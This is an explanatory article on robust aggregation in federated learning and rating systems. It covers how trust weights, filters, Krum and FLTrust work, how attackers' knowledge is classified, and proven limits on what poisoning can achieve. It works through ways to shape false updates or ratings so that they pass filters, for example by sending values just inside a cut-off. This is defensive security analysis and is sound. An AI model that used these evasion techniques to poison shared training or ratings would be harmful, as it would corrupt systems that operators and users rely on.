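# What attackers know about a defender's trust weights, and how well filtering defences hold up

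## How trust weights and filters work

Many computer systems combine contributions from unvetted people or machines into one result. For example, a marketplace turns buyers' ratings into a score for each seller, and a phone keyboard learns to predict the next word from what thousands of people type. Some contributors will send false material on purpose, so operators often give some contributors more influence than others. A *trust weight* is the number by which the operator scales one contributor's influence on the result. A *filter* discards contributions that look untrustworthy, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. The *aggregation rule* is the whole procedure, including weights and filter, that turns the contributions into one result.

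An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can shape a false contribution to get past it. Both the extra harm from that knowledge and any benefit to the operator of keeping the rule secret depend primarily on what the rule computes.

### The plain average

Averaging is the simplest rule, and one contributor can break it. Suppose four honest contributors send the numbers 2, 3, 3 and 4, whose average is 3. If a fifth sends 100, the average rises to 22.4. To make the average exactly 50, it would send 238.

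Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. Each contribution in their setting is a vector (a list of numbers), and their lemma covers every rule that multiplies the contributions V₁ … Vₙ by fixed non-zero weights λ₁ … λₙ and adds them up. An attacker in the last position who wants the result to equal some vector U sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

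and the result is U. A small weight doesn't help the operator, because the attacker simply sends something larger to make up for it. Setting λₙ to zero would help, but then the operator needs some way of telling which contributor is the malicious one. (Hitting U exactly does require sight of the honest contributions. Ruining the average only requires a big number.)

A fixed rating scale limits how far one rater can move the average. On a scale from one to five, one rater among 100 can move it by at most 0.04. An attacker needs more raters to move it further, which is why Sybil accounts, multiple accounts that one attacker secretly runs, matter so much in rating systems.

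### Federated learning

Much of the research on robust aggregation concerns *federated learning*, the training of one model from updates that many devices compute on their own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term at Google, with the aim of learning from phones without collecting what their owners type or photograph. Training runs in rounds, and each round has three steps:

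1. The server sends the current model to a random fraction of the devices, the *clients*.
2. Each of these clients trains the model a little further on its own data and sends the change, its *update*, back to the server.
3. The server combines the updates into one and applies that to the model.

For the third step, McMahan and colleagues used an average that weights each client by its number of training examples. This weight doesn't depend on trust, so a single malicious client can still steer the result anywhere. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some early deployments of federated learning: next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, credit-risk prediction at WeBank, and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

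Two features of federated learning make defence difficult. The raw data never leave the device, so the server can't check whether an update came from real data. Honest clients' updates also differ from one another, sometimes a lot, because one person's typing doesn't resemble the typing of the whole population. An update is a vector with one number for each model parameter, and even the two small digit-recognition networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had about 200,000 and 1.7 million parameters.

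### Rules for model updates

In computer science, a *Byzantine* participant is one that may send anything, and the defences below are usually called Byzantine-robust aggregation rules. Several of them simply compare the updates with one another.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each coordinate of the vectors separately. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the values that the clients sent for a given parameter and takes the middle one. The *trimmed mean* sorts them too, removes the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the n − 2k that remain. For the values 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3. The trimmed mean with k = 1 drops 2 and 100 and gives 3.33. Trimming normally discards honest values along with false ones, as it does with the 2 here. The operator has to pick k, which should be at least the number of malicious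 contributors, but can only guess that number.

Working coordinate by coordinate can produce a combined vector that no client sent. *Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, instead selects one client's whole update. Two colluding attackers can defeat the obvious way to do this, which is to choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. With the same honest values of 2, 3, 3 and 4, one attacker sends 100 and the other sends 22.4, which is the average of all six values. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so this method selects the second attacker's update.

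Krum avoids the problem by ignoring remote contributions. The operator assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious, and computes for each client i the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

where the sum runs only over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Vᵢ. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. With the five values 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100 and f = 1, each value has two neighbours that count. Either 3 scores 1, the values 2 and 4 score 2 each, and 100 scores 18,625. Krum returns 3.

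The name Krum covers slightly different rules. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) studies a version that leaves out only the f farthest vectors, where the original leaves out f + 1. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to pick a set of updates and then averages, for each parameter, the values nearest the median. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) explains that Bulyan adds the second stage because Krum measures only the distance between updates, and a single abnormal parameter can have a large effect on that distance.

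None of these rules gives the server any independent idea of what a good update looks like. Cao and colleagues designed *FLTrust* to supply one. The operator collects a small clean *root dataset*, of about 100 examples, by hand. (Google, for instance, has had employees type on Gboard to make one.) In every round the server trains on this dataset just as a client would, which yields a server update g₀. It then treats each client's update gᵢ as follows:

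1. It computes the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and negative for opposed ones.
2. It sets the trust score TSᵢ to that cosine, or to zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales gᵢ to the same length as g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge vector.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

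In one formula, the new global update is

g = Σ TSᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ ÷ Σ TSᵢ

An update 60 degrees away from the server's own therefore gets a score of 0.5, and anything at 90 degrees or more gets 0. The server compares client updates with its own but leaves its own out of the average. Its update would have a score of 1 and, though based on very few examples, could outweigh those of honest clients whose data are more representative.

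FLTrust computes its scores afresh in each round. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, carry the score over from one round to the next, and they base it on a test. The server takes a client's last update, scales it to length one, nudges its direction slightly and returns it to the client as though it were the new combined update. An honest client should respond with a fairly steady pull towards its own data. A malicious update, which the attacker computes so as to oppose the combined one, should swing about much more. The server turns the direction and length of the response into an abnormality value α and adjusts the client's running score:

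TS = TS₀ − α × (a fixed penalty)

A client whose score reaches zero is permanently excluded, and scores can rise only after a run of good behaviour, for example ten rounds. The weight of client i in the average is exp(TSᵢ), where TSᵢ is its score, divided by the sum of exp(TSⱼ) over all clients. The starting score in the experiments was 1, so a client still at that score carries only about 2.7 times the weight of one whose score is just above zero. A suspected client therefore keeps a fair amount of influence until it is excluded.

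### Rules for ratings

Reputation systems got to most of these ideas earlier. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that many later systems adopted. A seller with p positive and n negative ratings gets

(p + 1) / (p + n + 2)

which is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. A seller without any ratings starts at 0.5, and each rating moves the score a little less than the one before.

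Suppose nine honest buyers have each dealt with a seller five times, and each reports one good transaction and four bad ones. A tenth buyer, in league with the seller, reports 20 good ones. The seller cheats four times out of five but gets a beta score of (29 + 1) / (65 + 2), or about 0.45. Zhang (2012) sorts the remedies for false reports into discounting and filtering in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, an undergraduate project report that compares several trust models.

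*Discounting* multiplies each rater's positive and negative counts by a trust weight between 0 and 1 before they go into the formula. If the nine honest raters have a weight of 0.9 and the accomplice 0.1, the score drops to 0.25. In TRAVOS, a model that Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, the weights come from each rater's past accuracy. As Zhang describes it, the buyer finds other sellers that the rater rated at about the same level as the current seller, then checks how the buyer's own dealings with those sellers went. If the sellers a rater called "excellent" have mostly turned out badly, that rater's next "excellent" counts for little.

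Discarding outlying raters needs no such history. Whitby and colleagues added such a filter to the beta system in 2004, and Zhang sets out its steps. The operator computes the seller's score from all raters, then checks whether that score is plausible given each rater's ratings alone. If the score falls in the extreme tail of a rater's own beta distribution, for example the lowest or highest 1%, the operator removes that rater. The operator then recomputes the score and repeats the check until no more raters are removed. In the example, the accomplice's 20 good reports and no bad ones imply a score of at least 0.80 with 99% probability. The overall score of 0.45 is far below that, so the operator removes the accomplice and keeps the nine honest raters, which lowers the score to 0.21.

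*Iterative filtering* replaces this yes-or-no decision with a sliding weight. De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, score items and raters together, with ratings Eᵢⱼ (rater i on item j) between 0 and 1:

1. Give every rater the same trust, Tᵢⱼ = 1.
2. Compute each item's score rⱼ as the average of its ratings, weighted by trust.
3. Compute each rater's divergence dᵢ, the mean of (Eᵢⱼ − rⱼ)² over the items that the rater has rated.
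4. Set the new trust to Tᵢⱼ = cⱼ − dᵢ, where cⱼ is a constant that the operator chooses, and go back to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose c is 0.7, two honest raters both give one film 0.8 and another 0.2, and a third rater gives them 0 and 1. That third rater starts with one third of the total weight. The first pass cuts this share to 25% and the second to 20%, and it settles at about 14%, while the first film's score rises from 0.53 to 0.68. Every rating stays in the calculation. De Kerchove and Van Dooren prove that the process converges to a single answer as long as c is large enough to keep every weight from going negative. A very large c gives the plain average, while a small c sharply reduces the weight of raters who disagree with the rest.

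One test of iterative filtering used 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, and added 237 spammers who gave one star to every film except a favourite. The total change in the films' scores was 638 with plain averages and 267 with iterative filtering. That is a good result, but against spammers with a rather simple strategy, as the researchers more or less concede.

### What an attacker can imitate

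These rules vary, but they base a contributor's weight on only a few grounds, and an attacker can try to fake each one.

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, the tail filter and iterative filtering all favour contributions close to the majority, so an attacker has to imitate an ordinary contribution. Under the trimmed mean, a false value survives if it lies just inside the range that trimming leaves. Under Krum, a false update must be close to honest ones, because the attacker has too few accomplices to fill the update's list of nearest neighbours. These methods assume that honest contributors are the majority. If Sybil accounts outnumber them, the honest raters look like outliers and lose their influence, as Zhang points out for the beta filter.

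An attacker has more room when honest contributors differ more from one another. Yan and colleagues complain that the majority rules and FLTrust throw out honest clients with unusual data and so make the final model worse. That seems right, but loosening the rule to keep those clients also widens the range of false updates that can pass as merely unusual.

TRAVOS and RECESS base trust on past behaviour, so an attacker can build a good record by behaving well for a while. De Kerchove and Van Dooren expected the same attack on iterative filtering, where a cheater could rate a batch of items correctly and then use the trust this earned to shift the scores of a few targets. They thought such cheaters would be easy to catch, since shifting a target's score would take more coordinated ratings than there are honest ones. Attackers in marketplaces have an even easier option, which is to abandon an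 account with a bad record and open a new one with the default trust.

Agreement with the defender's reference is harder to fake when the attacker can't see it, because the attacker has to estimate it. However, FLTrust gives some weight to any update less than 90 degrees from the server's, so the estimate doesn't have to be close. A malicious client with ordinary data can get a rough idea of the server's direction by first training honestly and looking at the result. In a marketplace, the reference can be the buyer's own experience. iCLUB, a clustering method from 2011, relies on that experience where it can, and Zhang notes that buyers have no reason to lie to themselves. But most buyers have dealt with a given seller rarely or never, and iCLUB then turns to their experience with other sellers and, if that fails too, to the majority.

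### The parts that could be secret

An attacker who "knows the rule" may thus know some or all of the following, and an operator could try to hide any of them.

| Part | Examples | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Median, Krum or one of its variants, FLTrust | When the operator redesigns the system |
| Thresholds and settings | k in the trimmed mean, f in Krum, c in iterative filtering, the tail cut-off in the beta filter | Rarely |
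| Current trust weights | FLTrust's scores, RECESS's running scores, the discount on each rater | Every round, or with new ratings |
| Reference data | The root dataset, a buyer's own purchases | When someone collects more |
| Random draws | Which clients take part in a round, which root examples the server trains on, the nudge in a RECESS test | Every round |

The rules differ a good deal in how much a defender can keep secret. The median has no settings, so an attacker who knows it is in use knows the entire rule and lacks only the honest contributions. Krum adds the number f, which must be less than half the number of clients, so an attacker has only a few values to guess from. FLTrust has no threshold to hide, but an attacker can't get the root dataset by reading its code.

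Some operators may not want secrecy. Fang and colleagues observe that a provider might publish its aggregation rule so that participants will trust the system. Even if it hides the rule, a federated server has to send the updated model to the clients it selects in every round, so any malicious clients among them see the rule's output.

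## How an attacker's knowledge is defined

Suppose ten contributors each report a measurement of the same quantity. Eight of them are honest and report 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.4, which average 10. An attacker controls the other two and wants the result to be as high as possible. The operator takes the median of all ten reports, discards every report more than 1 away from it, and averages the rest.

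An attacker who doesn't know about the filter might send 20 twice. A plain average would rise to 12.0, but the median is only 10.05, halfway between the fifth and sixth of the ten values. The filter therefore keeps reports from 9.05 to 11.05 and throws out both 20s, giving a result of 10.00.

A *fully informed attacker* knows the filter and sees the honest reports before sending its own, so it can work out the cut-off in advance. Two high reports leave the median at 10.05 however high they are, so the largest value that survives the filter is 11.05. Sending that value twice gives a result of 10.21, and no other pair of reports does better.

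An attacker who knows the filter but can't see the honest reports has to guess the median. If the attacker guesses 9.8, they send 10.8 twice, and the result is 10.16. If they guess 10.3, they send 11.3 twice, and the filter discards both reports. Both guesses are off by the same amount, but the attacker loses about a quarter of the possible effect with the low guess and all of it with the high one. An attacker who is unsure should therefore guess low.

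### Knowledge and capability

Researchers distinguish an attacker's knowledge from its *capability*, which covers the share of contributors the attacker controls and how freely it can choose what they send.

In the example, even a fully informed attacker can reach at most 10.11 with one report, less than the 10.16 the attacker reached with two reports and a poor guess. With nine reports, the attacker would outnumber the honest contributors and wouldn't need any knowledge, because nine reports of 1,000 put the median at 1,000 and the filter then discards every honest report.

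For this reason, Fang and colleagues limit their attacker to fewer than half of the devices, though these may send any update. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021), a study of attacks on federated learning, sets the same limit. Below one half, assumptions vary widely. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) divides the research into two groups. One assumes that the attacker takes over real devices, which is expensive, and so controls less than 1% of the clients. The other assumes that the attacker uses fake clients, which are cheap because one machine can emulate many phones, and allows the attacker more than 10%.

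This choice also affects what the attacker knows. A real device holds real data, which the attacker can use to estimate what honest updates look like, while a fake client has none. Mozaffari and colleagues propose an attacker who combines the two by taking over a few devices and training a generative model on their data. The model then produces realistic data for many fake clients.

Attackers also differ in which updates they can send. In *model poisoning*, the attacker writes the update directly. In *data poisoning*, the attacker can only tamper with the training data. The device still computes the update from that data in the normal way, so the attacker can't produce just any vector. An experiment on the value of knowledge has to keep all of these factors the same. If an informed attacker with 20% of the clients does more damage than an uninformed one with 5%, nobody can tell how much of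 the extra damage comes from the information.

### The rule and the honest contributions

Fang and colleagues classify attackers by whether they know the aggregation rule, and by whether they know the training data and updates of the honest devices ("full knowledge") or only those of the devices they control ("partial knowledge"). An attacker who doesn't know the rule picks a likely one, computes an attack for it, and hopes the attack also works against the real one.

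Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cross the two axes, which gives four adversaries ("agr" is short for aggregation rule). Each has a counterpart in the ten-report example:

| Adversary | Knows the rule | Sees honest updates | Reports sent in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | Yes | Yes | 11.05 twice | 10.21 |
| agr-only | Yes | No | 10.8 twice (guessing a median of 9.8) | 10.16 |
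| updates-only | No | Yes | 10.4 twice | 10.08 |
| agnostic | No | No | 20 twice | 10.00 |

The agr-only attacker doesn't have the honest updates, so the malicious devices compute stand-ins for them from their own clean data. An attack computed for one aggregation rule is called a *tailored attack*.

The updates-only attacker needs a *rule-agnostic attack*, one that doesn't depend on which rule the server uses. Since most robust rules favour updates close to the majority, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr keep the false update near the honest ones. In one version, as Yan and colleagues describe it, the false update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the example, that distance is 0.8, so the attacker can report at most 10.4, the highest value within 0.8 of all eight honest reports. Many other rules would also let through such a cautious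 attack.

If the agr-only attacker had guessed 10.3, the updates-only attacker would have outperformed it, so the table doesn't reliably rank the two kinds of knowledge.

In all four cases the malicious clients can work together. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call the agnostic adversary the weakest possible one in federated learning, but *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) has since defined a weaker one, in which the compromised devices do not cooperate. Each device knows only its own data and the sequence of models it has received, and computes its false update alone. In the example, two such attackers might make both guesses at once, one sending 10.8 and the other 11.3. The filter would keep only the 10.8, and the result would be 10.09.

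An attacker can also know only part of the rule. Suppose an attacker sees all the honest reports and knows how the filter works, but doesn't know that its threshold is 1. An attacker who assumes a threshold of 0.5 sends 10.55 twice and gets a result of 10.11. An attacker who assumes a threshold of 2 sends 12.05, which the filter rejects.

### Finer scales

Older work on machine-learning security has more detailed scales. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of ten years of attacks, list four things that an attacker may know: the training data, the features (the properties of the input that the system uses), the learning algorithm, and the parameters that come out of training. They then define three levels:

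- *Perfect knowledge*, or white-box: the attacker knows all four.
- *Limited knowledge*, or gray-box: the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the data or the parameters. The attacker collects similar data and trains a substitute model, then designs the attack against that. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm has to substitute that too.
- *Zero knowledge*, or black-box: the attacker has no substantial knowledge of any of the four, but can send queries and look at the answers.

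Biggio and Roli add that even a zero-knowledge attacker knows something. Someone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was trained on animal pictures and takes pixels as input. Similarly, a contributor in the ten-report example knows which quantity everyone is measuring and can measure it too. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the filter would therefore have good reason to send a value less conspicuous than 20.

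*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give the FAIL model its name. *Features* are the properties of the data the attacker knows about, *Algorithm* is what the attacker knows about the learning method, and *Instances* are the training examples the attacker has. *Leverage* is the set of features the attacker can change, so it describes a capability rather than knowledge.

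They developed FAIL because a single scale from black-box to white-box fits real systems badly. One of their examples is a commercial malware detector with a public design and proprietary training data. Some of its features are known, such as the system calls a program makes, and others are secret, such as the program's reputation score. They note that security companies tend to rely more on secret features than on secret algorithms.

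Fang and colleagues took their two axes from this model. The rule corresponds to Algorithm and the honest data to Instances. They left out Features because an attacker who controls a device in federated learning already knows them. Features could matter in a rating system, for instance if the operator secretly gave more weight to older accounts.

FAIL also helps to find unstated assumptions. Suciu and colleagues apply it to Reject on Negative Impact, a filter that estimates how much each training example worsens the model and discards the most harmful ones. This defence relies on the attacker not knowing the training set, but its evaluation didn't include attackers who know enough about everything else. Suciu and colleagues got past the filter without learning the training set. Each of their false examples did little harm alone, so the filter kept them, but together they caused the error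 that the attacker wanted.

Systematisations of this kind haven't settled how to define an attacker's knowledge. *SoK* (2024), on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters so that a trained model misjudges them), criticises earlier overviews for treating the attacker's information too crudely. It calls for an account that also covers the attacker's data and computing resources, and the code and settings the attacker has seen. The crude treatment mattered less in 2017 and 2018, when most attacks assumed nearly complete knowledge.

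### Attackers of recommender systems

A recommender system suggests products, often by comparing one customer's ratings with those of others. Attackers add fake user profiles to promote or demote a product, which researchers call *shilling*. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, distinguish attackers largely by what they know about the ratings.

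In a *perfect-knowledge attack*, the fake profiles match the real ones in every respect except their ratings of the target product. Burke and colleagues think this is probably unrealistic. An *average attack* requires only the mean rating of each product, which the site often displays. A *random attack* requires only the mean and spread of all ratings combined.

None of these levels refers to the rule, although the same paper explains why the rule matters. A user-based system finds people whose ratings resemble the customer's, so fake profiles that copy real tastes work well. An item-based system finds products whose ratings rise and fall together across users. To fool an item-based system, the attacker has to vary the profiles so that the target's ratings rise and fall with those of products the customer likes. An attacker who has perfect knowledge of the ratings but doesn't know the rule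 could easily prepare the wrong attack.

Later papers use the terms *high-knowledge* and *low-knowledge* attacks more broadly. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (2022) includes the algorithm and its settings in high knowledge, along with the rating distribution and users' histories. A low-knowledge attacker has only general information from public sources.

### One label for different attackers

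The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box are now used so inconsistently that they can mean opposite things. Yan and colleagues, who proposed the RECESS defence, call a setting white-box when the attacker sees every honest contribution but doesn't know the rule, because their term refers to the honest clients' updates. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows every user's exact ratings but not the type of model.

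The reverse case is an attacker who knows the rule but sees no honest contributions. Yan and colleagues would call this setting black-box. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, would call it white-box, because they use that label when malicious clients can find out the server's aggregation rule. Yan and colleagues have a separate term, "pure white-box", for an attacker who also knows that RECESS is in place and how it works. In *RecAD* (2023), a software library for testing attacks on recommenders, a white-box attacker must know even more: the training data and the model's structure and parameters.

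Suciu and colleagues found the same problem in work on trained classifiers, where one paper's black-box attacker knew all the features and another's had only the raw data. They also appear to have made a slip themselves when they wrote that an attacker has "black-box access, if the information is public".

Researchers sometimes disagree about how much an attacker must know to carry out a particular attack. "A Little Is Enough", or LIE, adds a small amount of noise to the average of the honest updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr class it as assuming complete knowledge of those updates, whereas Yan and colleagues write that it needs no information about other honest clients. Both descriptions probably fit some version of the attack, because the average could come from the honest clients themselves or from an estimate made on the attacker's own devices.

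The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box are clearer when they describe only what an attacker knows about the defence. A *white-box attacker* knows the aggregation rule, its settings and the current trust weights. A *gray-box attacker* knows some of these, such as the rule but not its threshold. A *black-box attacker* knows none of them but may observe the system's outputs. Being able to see the honest contributions is separate from knowing the defence, and a white-box attacker who can also see them is fully informed.

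The meaning of "adaptive" also varies between papers. It usually describes an attack designed with the defence in mind. Zhao and colleagues use it more narrowly for attacks that target one known aggregation rule, while Mozaffari and colleagues apply it to defences that know how many malicious updates to expect in each round.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument for assuming a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no harm if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "The enemy knows the system" (quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

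The principle has a practical basis, because designs reach the opponent sooner or later. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a university textbook, lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering among the ways this happens. The secrecy should therefore lie entirely in a key, which users can replace after a leak much more easily than the whole system. Designers who follow the principle assume that the opponent has the design, but they don't have to publish it.

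*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) applies this to learning systems and dismisses any security that depends on the attacker's ignorance. But some aggregation rules have nothing that corresponds to a key. FLTrust's root dataset comes fairly close to one, as do the random draws a server makes each round. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a rule without settings, such as the median, has to be safe even against an attacker who knows it is in use.

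Most attackers cannot see the honest contributions, but they can guess them more easily than a good cryptographic key, because honest contributions resemble each other and the attacker can usually produce a few. Even an approximate guess helps. An attacker whose guess of the median was off by 0.25 still achieved three quarters of the possible effect, whereas an almost correct guess at a modern cipher key is useless.

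Researchers also assume full knowledge because it provides a worst case. Biggio and Roli recommend perfect-knowledge tests to find an upper limit on the damage, and Fang and colleagues use their full-knowledge attacker for the same purpose. However, a test measures only what one particular attack achieves, so its result is an upper limit only if no better attack exists. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later designed attacks that did considerably more damage than Fang and colleagues' attacks, partly because they solved the attacker's optimisation problem better. The operator needs a proof to establish a limit that holds against every attack.

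### The objection that such attackers are unrealistic

Many researchers doubt that fully informed attackers exist in practice. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), on search engines that learn from many users' clicks, calls access to all honest updates "a strong and impractical assumption". Researchers who make this assumption mostly agree. Fang and colleagues say it has limited applicability because the training data are spread over so many devices, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that their strongest adversary has limited practical significance. They use it to show how severe the threat could be and to let a provider test its own rule.

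Suciu and colleagues think such tests can mislead, because overestimating the attacker gives an inaccurate picture of the danger to real applications. An operator who relies on the tests might reject an adequate defence, or accept a less accurate model to protect against an attack that nobody can carry out.

Mouri and colleagues extend the objection to attackers who merely coordinate. They read earlier work as showing that a successful attack needs about 20% of the clients. In a system with a million participants, that means 200,000 devices, which must all stay in contact with the attacker to send matching updates. Clients come and go, firewalls may notice the traffic, and the server that issues the commands is a single point of failure. However, they report that their own attack, which needs no coordination, gets past eight defences, so operators still have reason for concern.

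The objection is convincing for one of the two axes, knowledge of the honest updates. In federated learning, these updates change every round and are on devices the attacker doesn't control, so seeing all of them would require breaking into the server or nearly every client. The rule is much easier to discover because it may stay the same for months, and a single leak reveals it for that whole period.

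Rating systems are the other way round, because sites commonly show honest ratings to everyone and keep only the formula secret, so an attacker who learns the formula can be close to fully informed. It therefore seems too generous to test a recommender only against low-knowledge attacks, as *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* does on the grounds that these are more practical. The operator can't learn from such a test what happens if the attacker finds out more.

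### Attackers who see the data first

Theorists have studied one part of this question with much more precision, namely how much an attacker gains by seeing the honest data before choosing the false data. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, compare two kinds of attacker. An *oblivious* attacker has to fix the corruption in advance, by altering the distribution from which the algorithm will draw its sample. An *adaptive* attacker waits for the honest sample and then alters a limited share of it. (This is yet another meaning of "adaptive". In research on online algorithms, the word describes an opponent who reacts to the algorithm's earlier behaviour.)

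Both attackers know the algorithm and the honest distribution. The only difference is that one also sees the actual sample, so the results below concern hiding the honest contributions, not hiding the algorithm.

Blanc and colleagues give an example in which an attacker gains a lot by seeing the sample. An algorithm tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and accepts if the number of heads is divisible by 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An attacker who must choose the corruption before the tosses can bias the coin slightly, but the last two digits of the count remain practically random. An attacker who sees the tosses and may change 100 of them, or 1%, can always bring the count to a multiple of 100.

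Few useful algorithms are this fragile. Blanc and colleagues proved that the two attackers are about equally strong against any *statistical query* algorithm, which uses the data only through approximate averages over the whole sample. As far as they knew, every algorithm proven robust to adversarial noise could be written in this form. They also proved that any algorithm can be modified so that attackers who can only add data gain little from seeing the sample, and they conjectured that the same is true for every kind of corruption.

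Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the equivalence using a simple modification. The operator collects a larger sample than the algorithm needs, lets the attacker corrupt it, and then runs the algorithm on a random selection from it. In the coin example, an attacker can still fix the number of heads in the large sample, but can't tell which tosses the operator will select, so the number of heads in the selection is random.

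If the original algorithm needs n data points, the larger sample has to contain on the order of

m = n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴

points. Here d is the number of values that the attacker may turn a single point into (counting no change as one), and ε is the largest difference allowed between the two cases in the probability of any outcome. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping the data private doesn't give much more robustness than making them public.

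"Polynomially larger" can still be very large. For n = 100, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 480 billion points, not counting a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. This is an upper limit and far fewer may be enough, but some increase is unavoidable. In one task that Blanc and Valiant analyse, the algorithm has to estimate how many of a million possible values occur, while the attacker may delete data. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, 1,000 points are enough against an attacker who can't see the sample, but about a million are needed against one who can.

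For another task, testing the mean of a normal distribution, they cite a result by Canonne and colleagues that raises the requirement from n to roughly n^(4/3), for example from 1,000 to about 10,000. Their October 2026 revision also mentions a later result about data with infinitely many possible values. In that setting, a finite sample is enough to solve one learning task if the attacker adds data without seeing the honest data, but no finite sample is enough if the attacker sees the honest data first.

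Seeing the honest reports helped the attacker in the ten-report example because the median of so few values is hard to predict. If 10,000 honest people reported with the same spread and their errors followed a normal distribution, the median would typically vary by only about 0.003 from one sample to the next. An attacker who knew the distribution could then aim almost exactly at the cut-off without seeing any reports.

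A federated server that receives updates from 50 clients per round can't collect thousands of times more updates and discard most of them. The theorems also assume that all the data come from one distribution, which isn't true of the server's clients. In such a system, hiding the honest updates may well reduce the harm an attacker can do.

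## Proven limits on harm in learning systems

An operator who can't count on secrecy needs a *worst-case guarantee*, a theorem that puts an upper limit on the harm any attack can do. The theorem usually gives a maximum error that holds whatever malicious contributors submit, provided that they make up at most a share e of all contributors and that honest contributions vary by no more than a stated amount.

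The limit is the same however much the attacker knows, because the theorem covers every possible set. Knowledge helps an attacker choose which contributions to send, but the theorem already allows for the best choice. An attacker who has to guess may do less harm than the limit. The limit holds only while both conditions do, and enough Sybil accounts break the first one.

### The median of a single number

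Suppose many contributors each report one number. Honest reports follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A share e of the contributors are malicious and want to make the median as high as possible.

For the median to reach a value m, at least half of all reports must be m or higher. The attackers can supply at most a share e. The honest contributors make up the other 1 − e, and a fraction 1 − F(m) of them report more than m, where F is the honest distribution function (the fraction of honest reports below a given value). Therefore

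e + (1 − e)(1 − F(m)) ≥ 1/2

which rearranges to

F(m) ≤ 1 / (2(1 − e))

With 10% malicious contributors, the right-hand side is 0.556. A normal distribution reaches that level 0.14 standard deviations above its mean, so the median can't move any farther than that. Other shares give these limits:

| Malicious share | Farthest the median can move |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14s |
| 20% | 0.32s |
| 30% | 0.57s |
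| 40% | 0.97s |
| 49% | 2.06s |

The attackers can reach the limit by sending any values above m, such as a million. They don't need to know m, the honest reports or even that the operator uses a median. An attacker who wrongly believed the operator took a plain average would send the same values.

The ten-report example shows how unusual this is. If the operator took the median, an attacker who blindly sent 20 twice would raise the result from 10.00 to 10.05, and a fully informed attacker could not raise it further. The filter did better than the median against the blind attack, with a result of 10.00, but worse against an attacker who knew the filter, with a result of 10.21.

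The difference comes from how each rule treats a report that gets larger. Raising one report can never lower the median, so the best attack is always to send the highest value possible. The filter removes a report raised past the cut-off, so the attacker gains by knowing where the cut-off is.

The trimmed mean behaves like the median here. Suppose it drops the highest and lowest 10% of reports, and 10% of the contributors are malicious and send a million. The rule discards every false report, but it also discards the lowest 10%, which are all honest, so the remaining reports skew high. The result rises by 0.21s, more than the median would.

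### Half the contributors

The limits in the table grow without bound as the malicious share approaches one half. A rule's *breakdown point* is the malicious share at which its error can become unlimited. The plain average has a breakdown point of practically zero, since a single malicious contributor can make its error unlimited. The median's breakdown point is one half, and no rule that relies only on the contributions can do better.

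To see why, suppose 50 contributors report 0 and another 50 report 1,000. The true value could be 0, with the second group lying, or 1,000, with the first group lying. The server receives the same reports either way, so any rule must return the same result in both cases. That result is at least 500 away from the truth in one of them, and replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make the error arbitrarily large.

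Randomising the rule doesn't help, because the average error would still be at least 500 in one case. Keeping the rule secret doesn't help either, because the attackers report what honest people would report if the truth were different, whatever the rule is. An operator needs outside evidence to tell the groups apart, such as the clean root dataset that FLTrust uses.

### Millions of parameters

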